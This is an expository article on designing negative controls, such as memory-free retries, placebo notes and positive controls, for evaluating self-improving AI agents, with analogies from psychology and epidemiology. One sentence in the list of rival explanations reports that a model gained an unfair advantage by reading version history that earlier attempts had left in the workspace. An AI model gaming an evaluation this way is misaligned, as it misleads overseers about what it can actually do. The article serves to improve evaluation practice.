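# Negative controls in evaluations of self-improving AI agents

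## Self-improving agents and the rival explanations of a gain

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps, with tools or in an environment, to finish a task. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, searches a program's files, edits some of them and runs the tests. Many agents start every task from the same condition, so what happened in one task has no effect on the next. A self-improving agent keeps something from its earlier attempts that can change its later ones. An attempt here means one complete try at one task, from a reset starting state to success, failure or the step limit.

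Developers of self-improving agents usually report that scores rise once the agent has stored some experience. The stored experience may well be the cause, but the higher-scoring agent has often also had more tries, more text in its prompt or better luck than the agent it is compared with. Researchers can separate these causes with negative controls, which are comparisons in which the mechanism credited with the gain cannot act but the other possible causes still can.

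### The memory loop

The easiest design to picture stores experience as text. The agent attempts a task and receives a result, such as whether it passed a test suite. A language model, often the same one, then writes a note about the attempt, and the surrounding program saves the note in a memory bank. When the next task arrives, a search step called recall selects notes that look relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model acts. The cycle then repeats.

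Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, write one turn of this loop in symbols. At step t the agent faces a task xₜ and has a memory Mₜ. Stripped down a little, the turn has four parts:

- Rₜ = R(Mₜ, xₜ), where the search step R selects notes from memory;
- yₜ = F(C(xₜ, Rₜ)), where C builds a prompt from the task and the notes, and the language model F produces an output;
- mₜ = h(xₜ, yₜ, fₜ), where h makes a new note from the task, the output and the feedback fₜ;
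- Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, mₜ), where U updates the memory, by simply appending the note or by merging and pruning.

F has no time index because the model never changes. So if the environment actually resets between tasks, past experience can affect the output yₜ only through the retrieved notes Rₜ. This makes the design unusually easy to test, because an experimenter can cut the only intended route for past experience by blocking or replacing Rₜ.

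The notes vary a good deal in content. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-tested two established methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory summarises successful attempts as step-by-step routines and shows the agent all of them on every later task. ReasoningBank writes looser insights, drawn from both failures and successes, and retrieves only those that best match the current task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish raw records of what the agent did from rules that a model infers from those records. They worry about the rules because a wrong one can shape the next attempt, and a model reading that attempt's transcript may infer the same rule again, even after someone has deleted the original.

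Methods also differ in whether the agent uses a note on the same task or on new ones. Reflexion, an early method from 2023, writes a verbal lesson after a failure and uses it when the agent retries the task. Other methods carry notes over to tasks the agent has never seen. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, warn against treating success on a retried task as evidence of success on new tasks, and against confusing either with the effect of more attempts.

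### Where an agent keeps the change

Besides text memory, some systems keep a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Agent-RLVR, for example, uses unit tests to find failed coding attempts, obtains guided retries that succeed, and trains the model on the results. Other systems keep the change in the harness, the agent's own code around the model, which assembles prompts, runs tools and controls when to stop. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model with fixed weights uses evidence from its own execution traces to propose limited edits to its harness, and an acceptance rule determines which edits stay. The paper reports a higher pass rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

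Zhou and colleagues sort their 108 methods in roughly this way, with 51 under memory, skills, tools and context, 43 under changes to the agent's architecture, and 14 under changes to model weights. A skill here is a reusable procedure, either written instructions or a small program. The grouping is partly a matter of judgment, and the earlier *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) splits an agent into model, context, tools and architecture. Commercial coding products favor stored text and skills even more strongly. As of September 2026, Zhou and colleagues found none that publicly offered to update a model's weights from a customer's own code.

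Most of the controlled evidence concerns text memory, because experimenters can manipulate it more precisely than retrained weights. They can delete one note, swap another for irrelevant text of the same length, or switch off the search step. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a change deeper in the agent influences more of its decisions and is harder to attribute or reverse. Findings about text memory therefore may not carry over to agents that rewrite their weights or code.

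### What the usual report measures

Researchers measure these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding success. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, uses real GitHub issues from Python projects and checks each fix by running the project's tests.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@1 is the pass rate with one attempt per task, and it can also be estimated from several independent attempts per task. Cumulative success, often written pass@k, is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likens the extra attempts to more "shots on goal".

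Cumulative success can rise with the number of attempts, k, even when the agent learns nothing. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, that gives 50% after one attempt, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with ones the agent rarely or never solves, which makes the rise smaller. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, pass@1 is still 50%, but retries add nothing. Pass@1 alone therefore can't show how much retries help, so measuring their effect requires running them.

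A score labelled "pass@1" can reflect more than one attempt. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which an agent makes five independent attempts and the benchmark's own tests are used to select a correct one, if there is one. The pass@1 and pass@5 for this condition are therefore identical.

Papers on self-improvement typically report one score with the mechanism and one without it. For example, the survey by Zhou and colleagues lists a rise from 68.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified for MemCoder, which draws its memory from a repository's past code changes. Several other methods in the same table have only a final score. Two scores are more informative than one, but they still don't establish what caused the gain, as a small study of bug repair shows.

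In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on gpt-5.4-mini on 75 real Python bugs, six times each. Of the 449 first attempts that yielded a result, 268 (60%) passed. The agent then retried each of the 181 failures with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt in its prompt, and 71 retries passed. Counting both tries, the agent succeeded in 339 of the 449 cases, or 76%.

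Plain retries could account for about three quarters of the apparent benefit of remembering failures. The pass rate was 60% without memory and 76% with it, a difference of 16 points. The researchers also retried all 181 failures with the original prompt and nothing added, and 54 passed, enough to raise the rate from 60% to 72%. On those 181 failures, the transcript's advantage over a plain retry was 9.4 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 19.

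Even if those 9.4 points are real, it is unclear what produced them. The transcript appeared under a header with a notice that the previous attempt had failed, so each memory condition was what the researchers call a "package" of notice and content. Also, 14% of retries with the transcript ended without any edits to the program's source files, compared with 31% of plain retries. The transcript may have supplied useful facts about the bug, or it may mostly have made the agent less likely to stop early.

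### The rival explanations

These are the main ways in which a score can rise without the agent having made use of what it learned.

- The agent got another attempt. Its output varies from one try to the next, so some tasks yield to a retry that carries nothing over; in *VRL-Bench* (2026) the memory-free condition climbed from 36% to 50% like this.
- It had more text to work from, or more computation. Notes lengthen the prompt and writing them takes extra model calls, and the same allowance might have helped as much in the form of longer reasoning.
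- The mere presence of stored state changed the agent's behaviour. A block of text under the heading of past experience might lead a model to check its work or persist for longer, whatever the block contains.
- The agent copied a stored answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic equation: a memory may hold the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0, or it may hold the formula, and only the formula is of use on the next equation.
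- Luck and selection inflated the number. Identical runs give different scores, and a process that keeps whichever version did best on a few tasks will keep some lucky ones, which is how Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, came to measure overstatements of 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks.
- The tasks came in a favourable order. In the web-browsing experiments of Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points when tasks ran roughly from easy to hard and lost 4.5 when the researchers shuffled them.
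- The arms of the experiment (its "with" and "without" conditions) differed in some way that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference from computing resources alone, and Anthropic has also seen its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the workspace.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and none rules out a real effect of memory. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a second attempt without memory added 2 to 3 points on long tasks, while a second attempt with helpful notes added 20 to 31, so the extra attempt alone cannot explain most of the gain with notes.

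Memory can also do harm, which a careless comparison will hide. Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL, a method that distils general insights from past attempts, on simulated household tasks that had not been used to build the memory. Compared with an agent without memory, it raised the success rate from 70% to 88% with one model but lowered it from 29% to 7% with another. If a retry raises the score by 12 points and the notes lower it by 5, an agent given both will score 7 points higher than an agent given neither. Someone comparing only those two agents could credit the notes with a gain that they reduced.

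### Why the cause matters

For someone who only wants more bugs fixed, the agent with memory is the better product if it fixes more of them, whatever the cause. But the cause still matters for deciding how to spend money. In the repair study by Ye and colleagues, a plain retry cost about 2.1 US cents on average, the transcript added 0.4 cents, and a lesson written by the model added 0.9 cents. A buyer who learns that most of the benefit comes from retrying may prefer to spend the money on more retries.

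Rival explanations matter more when the claim is that an AI system improves itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates product claims, which are about how well the final system performs, from process claims, which are about whether gains build up over rounds, whether they recur when the whole process is rerun, and whether the system has become better at improving. "Recursive self-improvement" is a process claim, since it means that each improvement helps to bring about further ones. The rival explanations mostly do not support such a claim. If a gain came from extra attempts, those attempts must be repeated on every new task. A copied answer is no help once the tasks change, and a lucky score tends to fall back on a rerun. Extrapolating a rising curve assumes that the gains came from something the system kept and can build on.

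Published studies often don't report enough for a reader to rule out rival explanations of a gain. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 37% included a comparison that matched the system's budget, 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full process, and 19% reported a null control, such as a run with shuffled feedback. These figures are rough because an AI assistant did most of the coding. Null controls turned up more often in a random sample that humans checked (28%) than in the remaining studies (15%), so the true share may be higher than 19%, though still a minority.

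When researchers do add the missing comparison, self-improvement sometimes beats the control and sometimes doesn't. Wang and colleagues compared agents that rewrite their own harness with agents that used the same budget for repeated attempts. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, rewriting the harness did no better than repeated attempts, and the gains came largely from having several tries. On long video-game-like puzzles, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules while playing, rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated attempts by a wide margin.

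## What a negative control can and cannot show

In the harness experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the repeated attempts served as a negative control, because extra tries could raise the score in both arms but self-modification could raise it in only one. A sound negative control meets two conditions:

- the mechanism that gets the credit for the gain cannot act in the control;
- every rival cause acts in the control as strongly as in the treated arm, the arm that has the mechanism.

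### The subtraction

Let B be the score of the agent with nothing added, T the score in the treated arm and C the score in the control. Let M be the effect of the mechanism, and S the combined effect of everything that came along with it, such as an extra attempt or a longer prompt. If both conditions hold, then

- T = B + M + S
- C = B + S
- T − C = M

If a report gives scores only with and without the mechanism, readers can calculate T − B, which equals M + S, but they cannot separate M from S without C. In the bug-repair study by Ye, Zhou and colleagues, plain retries provided C, and M was only about 4 of the 16 points.

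A control that breaks one of the conditions gives the wrong answer for M. Suppose a share a of the mechanism's effect leaks into the control, and the rival causes add S′ there instead of S. The subtraction then gives

T − C = (1 − a)M + (S − S′)

In an invented example, an agent starts by passing 50% of its tasks, then gains 10 points from rival causes and 6 from memory, and so scores 66%. A sound control would score 60%, giving the correct difference of 6 points. If the "memory-free" agent can still read files left over from earlier attempts and gets a third of memory's benefit from them, the control scores 62% and memory seems to add only 4 points. If there is no leak but the control gets fewer attempts, so that the rival causes add 4 points instead of 10, it scores 54% and memory seems to add 12 points, twice its real effect.

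The equations also assume that the effects add up, which they often won't. Notes about a failed attempt are useless without a second attempt, and an agent that already passes 95% of its tasks has little room to improve. In these cases, T − C still measures the effect of adding the mechanism, but only for an agent that already has the extra attempts and text, and only on that set of tasks.

### Baselines, ablations, placebos and positive controls

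A plain baseline is the agent without the new method. It usually violates the second condition, because removing the memory also removes the extra attempts and text. An ablation removes only one component from the finished system. Some ablations are good negative controls, but deleting the notes from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so the agent loses more than information. A placebo is a negative control that replaces the removed material with something of the same form and size that lacks the information in question, such as a note with no useful content.

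A positive control is a comparison in which the mechanism must show an effect if the test works. For a memory system, the experimenter might plant a note containing the correct fix and check that the agent's score goes up. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a collaboration of health-data researchers, describes both negative and positive controls as research questions "where the answer is already known". For a negative control, that answer is no effect.

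### Tones and shocks

Psychologists argued about these problems long before language models existed. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another. If a tone regularly comes before a shock, a rat starts to show fear when it hears the tone. But the rat could react to the tone for other reasons. Shocks might make it jumpy at any sound, and a sound it has heard many times may affect it differently from a new one.

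Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, argued that none of the six control procedures then in use could separate the learned relation from these other effects. He held that a control should keep as many features of the experiment as possible while removing the dependence of the shock on the tone. Playing only the tone fails this criterion because the animal never gets a shock, and giving only shocks fails because the tone is new to the animal at the test.

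An increasingly popular alternative was to present both tones and shocks but never close together. The animal can then learn that the tone means safety, so the researcher compares two kinds of learning instead of comparing learning with no learning. In a 1965 experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo, dogs had learned a response that postponed shocks, and they responded faster when they were more afraid. The tone later slowed the response substantially in dogs that had received tones and shocks explicitly apart, but made little difference in dogs that had heard only tones. A control group that has learned to feel safe would exaggerate the effect of conditioning in the treated group.

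Rescorla proposed a "truly random" control, in which tones and shocks follow independent random schedules. The control animals get as many tones and shocks as the experimental animals, and some coincide by chance, but the tone carries no information about when a shock will come. With this design, the researcher doesn't need a complete list of rival causes, because any effects that tones and shocks have on their own occur in both groups.

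The chance pairings could also teach the animal something, which would break the first condition. Rescorla (1968) tested this in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, using 24 rats in three groups of eight. The CS, or conditioned stimulus, was a tone, and every rat heard twelve two-minute tones per two-hour session.

- One group got 12 shocks per session at random times.
- The "gated" group had the same schedule, except that the equipment cancelled every shock that fell outside a tone. That left an average of 2.4 per session.
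- The remaining group got an average of 2.4 shocks per session at random times.

The gated rats therefore had as many tone–shock pairings as the rats given 12 random shocks, and as many shocks overall as the rats given 2.4. Rescorla then played the tone while the rats pressed a lever for food, and measured fear by how much their pressing slowed. The tone had little effect on either random group, but the gated rats slowed sharply.

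A larger experiment, with 80 rats in ten groups, varied the chance of a shock in each two-minute interval. Rats with a 10% chance during the tone and none at other times feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 40% chance at all times. If fear depended only on how often the tone and shock were paired, the second group would have feared the tone more, because they had experienced far more shocks during tones.

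Even so, the random control was not always neutral. *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure*, a McMaster University thesis, began from pilot work in which random presentation made animals respond less during the signal, and other researchers later found that the procedure can produce learning. Rescorla had accepted that an experimenter's idea of random might not match what goes on in the animal. Experimenters therefore need to check in each new setting that the mechanism is really absent from the control. This includes tests of agents, since a note that looks irrelevant to the experimenter may still contain a command that the agent can use.

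### Results that the treatment could not have changed

Rescorla used control conditions, meaning that he changed what the animals received. A researcher can also leave the treatment alone and look at a control outcome, a result the treatment could not have changed. If the treated group does better on that result too, something other than the treatment caused that difference. Control outcomes are especially useful in epidemiology, where researchers often can't decide who gets a treatment.

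Influenza vaccination is a well-known case. Many observational studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones, but the vaccinated people might have been healthier to begin with. Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. They compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the flu season, and before and after it, when a vaccine should have little or no influenza to prevent. The figures below are relative risks, so 0.39 means that vaccinated people had 39% of the risk that unvaccinated people had.

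| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalization for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The vaccine's apparent benefit was largest before the flu season began, when there was no flu to prevent. Adjusting for people's recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1 in every period, so it did not reduce the bias. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the bias was large enough to account for the entire apparent benefit during the season. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* repeated the check on about 140,000 older people in Manitoba and again found the largest apparent benefit before the season.

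A control outcome is often better at detecting a bias than at measuring it. Subtracting the figure from before the season, as if it measured the bias exactly, would imply that vaccination raises the risk of death during the flu season. More likely, the bias faded over the winter as some of the frail people who had gone unvaccinated died. The 0.56 during the season is about halfway between the 0.39 before it and the 0.74 after it. By a rough calculation, a steadily fading bias would produce about that figure even if the vaccine had no effect on deaths.

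The result also does not mean that the vaccine is useless. *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* cites a randomized trial in people aged 60 and over, in which the vaccine was 58% effective at preventing confirmed influenza illness. Jackson and colleagues undermined one kind of evidence for a much larger claim about deaths.

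Some researchers also questioned whether the control outcome met the first condition. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports the objection that some influenza circulates in the months around the official season, so the vaccine could have prevented some deaths then. It also describes a later analysis in which the apparent benefit outside the season disappeared after researchers used a statistical technique to imitate random assignment. This supports the explanation that healthier people were getting vaccinated.

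Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen gave the general account of negative controls in 2010, borrowing the idea from laboratory experiments. As Bots, Schultze and colleagues restate it in *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026), a researcher can replace the outcome with one that the treatment does not affect, or replace the treatment with one that does not affect the outcome. The substitute must be open to the same biases as the original. Nobody can fully verify this, and few researchers argue for it. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

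Without such an argument, a failed control is hard to interpret. A false association in the control may come from a problem, such as measurement error, that the main comparison doesn't have (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*).

For an agent with memory, one control outcome is its score on the tasks it attempts before anything is stored in memory. If the arm with memory outscores the arm without it on these tasks by more than chance would explain, the arms differ in some other way. Later tasks that memory should not help with can serve the same purpose.

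### Practice and placebo training in people

The closest human parallel to repeated agent attempts comes from cognitive training, in which people practise mental tasks to try to improve their general abilities. Participants take a test before and after the training, and they tend to score higher the second time whether or not they have trained. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that this practice effect is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the two tests are identical, and 0.22 to 0.23 when the second is an alternate version. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores on many tests rise until about the third sitting and then level off.

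Researchers therefore also test an untrained group twice. This passive control accounts for practice on the test, but not for the effort and expectations that come with weeks of training. So some studies add an active control group, which does a different activity on a similar schedule. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, argue that this activity should be demanding, that participants should expect it to work, and that it should lack only the element that supposedly improves the mind.

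An agent's memory-free retry resembles the passive control but is cleaner, because a properly reset agent retains nothing from its first attempt, while a person retaking a test remembers some of it. The active control is more like a placebo memory.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of control matters in studies of people. Gobet and Sala pooled meta-analyses of training with memory tasks, video games, music, chess and exercise games to estimate its effect on abilities only loosely related to what people had practised. The average benefit was 0.12 standard deviations across all studies. It fell to 0.00 when they used only studies with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Because they made both changes together, the whole drop can't be attributed to the better controls.

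*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) found a different result for working memory, the ability to hold and process information over short periods. Healthy adults who trained gained 0.19 standard deviations relative to controls, whether the controls were active or passive. The disagreement may come partly from the outcomes measured, because working memory is much closer to what most of these people had practised.

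Another possible reason is that many active controls are too weak to differ from no treatment. *Working Memory Training and Speech in Noise Comprehension in Older Adults* suggests this about the placebo version of one commercial program, which may take less effort than the real training. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* found two studies whose "active placebo" was a class in software such as Microsoft Excel, which few people would expect to improve their thinking. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that reported medium to large benefits in nearly all of its studies of one program, in which the control group often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. A study that compared the same program with a demanding visual-search task found small gains on closely related tasks and none on distant ones. Active controls evidently don't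 always meet the second condition.

Even a well-matched control does not show how far a gain extends. Rodas and colleagues found that training improved people's scores by an average of 1.14 standard deviations on tests very similar to the training tasks, six times the benefit on other tests of working memory. The benefit was about zero for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

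### Reading the results

An experiment with all three arms gives a score for the baseline (B), the control (C) and the treated arm (T). The main patterns are these:

| Pattern | Natural reading | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| T above C, C close to B | The mechanism produced most of the gain | The control may have missed a rival cause |
| T above C, C above B | The mechanism and the rival causes both contributed | A poor match between the arms would distort the split |
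| T close to C, both above B | Rival causes account for the gain | The mechanism may not have been working, or may have leaked into the control |
| T below C | The mechanism did harm | The control may have had an advantage of its own |
| All three close together | There is no gain to explain | The tasks may be too easy or too hard to show one |

T can be close to C even when the notes in memory are useful, because the search step may never have retrieved them or a formatting error may have kept them out of the prompt. A positive control can distinguish these failures from unhelpful notes. If a planted note with the correct fix raises the score a lot, then notes are reaching the agent and it can use them, so the lack of a gain probably reflects what the real notes contain. If the planted note makes no difference, the experiment provides almost no evidence about the real notes. Rescorla's gated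 rats served as a positive control. They slowed down so clearly that the lever test could evidently detect fear, so the flat results in the random groups could be taken as evidence that those rats had little or no fear.

An experiment that detects a planted fix may still miss a gain of a few points, because a planted fix is a very strong signal. With pass rates near 50% and a separate set of 50 tasks in each arm, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between the arms extends about 20 points either way. An observed difference of zero would then be compatible with a memory that helps a lot or one that does serious harm. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result.

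A negative control can also match the baseline because two opposite effects cancel out. Irrelevant notes might add 5 points by making an agent persist for longer and take away 5 by distracting it. T − C would still be correct if both effects were as strong in the treated arm as in the control arm. But a researcher who concluded that extra text is harmless and dropped the control from the next experiment could misestimate the treatment's effect if the two effects no longer cancelled out.

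Evaluators should also compare T with C directly. *Interventions for subjective cognitive decline* pooled trials of cognitive training in people who felt that their memory was getting worse. The benefit was 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.33) in studies with non-active controls and 0.02 (−0.19 to 0.22) in studies with active controls. Only the larger benefit is statistically significant, but the choice of control may still have made little difference, because the intervals overlap a great deal and only three studies had active controls.

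A gap between T and C can also appear because the control got worse. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training* describes a re-evaluation of studies that had credited working memory training with gains in fluid intelligence. The significant results came from drops in the control groups' scores between the two tests. Publishing all the scores in each arm, not just the difference between arms, lets readers spot this.

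## Repeated attempts: retrying without memory

To find out how much of a gain comes from extra attempts, an experimenter can add a control arm in which the agent retries tasks without memory of earlier attempts. Some papers call this resampling or regeneration. The benefit of retrying can't be calculated from the first-attempt score alone, because it also depends on how difficulty varies across the tasks.

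### What retrying alone can add

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its tasks on the first attempt. If every task has the same chance of success, p = 0.4, and attempts are independent, the expected share of tasks passed at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is 64% for two attempts and 78% for three, without any learning.

Suppose instead that half the tasks have p = 0.8 and the other half have p = 0. The first-attempt score is still 40%. With two attempts, the agent solves 96% of the feasible half, or 48% of all tasks. Its score can't exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets.

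The general formula, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, averages 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the tasks, where pᵢ is the success chance on task i. For two attempts (k = 2), this equals 1 − (1 − p̄)² − V, where p̄ is the average chance and V is the variance of the chances across tasks. In the second example, V is 0.16, which is the whole gap between 64% and 48%. A first-attempt score is enough to calculate p̄ but not V, so putting the average into the simple formula overstates the benefit of retrying unless all the tasks are equally hard.

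The simple formula can greatly overstate the success rate. In the bug-repair study by Ye and colleagues, the agent passed 60% of first attempts, so the formula predicts 84% after a plain retry, but the actual figure was 72%. In *VRL-Bench*, one model solved 28 of 100 shopping tasks on its first attempt and 39 within six attempts, while the formula predicts 86.

Several independent attempts at each task show how much the chance of success varies between tasks. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate of its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in five attempts and k = 2, this gives 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Using the observed rate of 2/5 as the chance of success on each attempt gives 1 − (1 − 2/5)², or 64%, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys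 Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that this method is biased. The standard estimate is zero whenever an agent never succeeds, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this does not mean the true chance is zero. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

These independent attempts are themselves a retry arm, so evaluators have to run one. Published scores can rarely replace it, because many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

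### How luck looks like recovery

Experiments on learning from failure usually rerun only the failures. Here is what happens to the two imaginary benchmarks, with 100 tasks each, when an agent that has learned nothing attempts every task twice:

| | Every task has p = 0.4 | Half have p = 0.8, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the first attempt | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, pass the second | 24 | 8 |
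| Pass the first attempt | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, fail the second | 24 | 8 |

The failed tasks scored 0% the first time because the experimenter picked them for failing. On the rerun they score 40% or 13%. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to score closer to its true average the next time. The successes also regress when rerun, and their losses exactly cancel the gains, so the second attempt at all 100 tasks again scores 40%. An experimenter who keeps every success and retries every failure counts only the gains.

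An evaluation can avoid this by rerunning every task and scoring only the second attempt, or by rerunning only the failures and including a memory-free arm on the same failures. Ye and colleagues took the second approach, and plain retries fixed 29.8% of the failures of gpt-5.4-mini and 43.5% of those of the larger gpt-5.4. Some failures were much easier to fix than others. The smaller model retried each of its 181 failures under five conditions, four of which included some form of memory. It failed all five times on 63 and passed all five times on 17, so almost any memory method tested without a memory-free arm would have been credited with fixing those 17.

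In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found signs of the same thing outside coding. They asked eight models to write new trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and then to replace the questions that broke the rules. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but a bare instruction to replace the failed questions did about as well as two of the three kinds of written self-critique. When a second try failed, it repeated the same kind of fault 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected if faults were drawn at random from the usual mix. Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the gains largely to having another chance. The models knew which questions had failed, however, so the retries were not entirely memory-free.

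### The first comparisons

Researchers have compared reflection with retrying since the method's early days. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested their method on 134 simulated household tasks. Their baseline was a real retry control, an agent that restarted under the same conditions but without the written lesson. Reflexion solved 130 of the tasks over 12 attempts, while the baseline stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On a shopping task, Reflexion showed no significant gain, and the researchers stopped after four attempts.

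Their question-answering result is odder, because the baselines recovered none of the failed questions on later attempts. When *VRL-Bench* revisited this setting with a different model, memory-free retries recovered 14 of 64 failures. If retries never recover anything, the remaining questions may be impossible for the agent, or the agent may be giving nearly the same answer every time.

Reflexion's best-known coding result is a score of 91% on a set of Python problems, against 80% for GPT-4. The Reflexion agent could revise its program, while GPT-4 had only one attempt, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reflection from that of extra tries.

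*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of deciding when a model should stop correcting its answer. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With this method, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, two rounds of self-correction lowered the scores to 74.7% and 41.8%.

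The agent revises only the answers that the answer key marks wrong, so again its score can rise but not fall. The multiple-choice test has five options per question. An agent that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried, stopping once its answer matched the key, would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, which is nearly all of the reported improvement.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) let a model write several programs and repair the ones that failed, then compared the result with the same total number of programs written independently. For GPT-4 on a set of programming challenges, ten initial programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 independent programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22. Any benefit from repair was small and depended on the balance between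 initial programs and repairs.

### Building the retry arm

All arms should share the same first attempt. The experimenter runs it once, keeps the result and lets each arm continue from the same failures. If two identical arms made separate first attempts at 100 tasks, each with p = 0.4, their scores would typically differ by about 7 points before memory had any effect.

The reset has to cover everything that could carry information between attempts, including files, conversation history, stored notes and the state of the environment. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) start every agent call in a new software container with an empty workspace. The memory arm gets the same reset but keeps its memory.

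Retries without memory need randomness to work as a control. A language model picks each word by sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. When the temperature is close to zero, a retry mostly repeats the failure, so the control can't show whether extra attempts alone would explain an improvement. In a side experiment in *VRL-Bench* that varied how often agents saw their reflections, 461 attempts exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, and none of them succeeded.

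Every arm also needs the same stopping rule, based on the same signal. If a test suite ends the process for the agent with memory, it should also end it for the retry arm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a retry baseline should use only failure signals that the deployed product will have, because otherwise the experiment measures correction with help the product won't get. If no such signal exists, the simplest solution is to give every arm the same fixed number of attempts. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five.

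The choice of budget can also determine which arm does better. In an invented example, a plain attempt uses 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and has a 0.4 probability of solving any given task, while a retry with a written lesson uses 20,000 tokens. After two attempts, the plain arm has solved 64% of the tasks and the lesson arm 70%. But the lesson arm has used 30,000 tokens per task, enough for three plain attempts, which would solve 78%. The plain arm is therefore 6 points behind when the arms get equal attempts and 8 points ahead when they get equal tokens. On the benchmark where half the tasks are impossible without help, a third plain attempt adds less than 2 points, so the choice of budget hardly matters.

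Huang and colleagues found that multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, scored lower than majority voting when both used the same number of responses. Debate among three copies scored 83.2% on the mathematics problems, slightly better than the 82.5% from a majority vote among three independent answers. But the debate used six responses, and a majority vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%.

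The agents being compared may also get different numbers of attempts. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a fresh agent passed 31.6% of scientific-coding tasks and a self-debugging agent passed 44.7%, but the self-debugging agent had three rounds of feedback. The 13-point gap therefore combines the effects of feedback and extra attempts. A retry with a structured record of one failure, which is a closer match, passed 36.8%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 38, which would mean the retry with the record passed two more tasks than the fresh agent.

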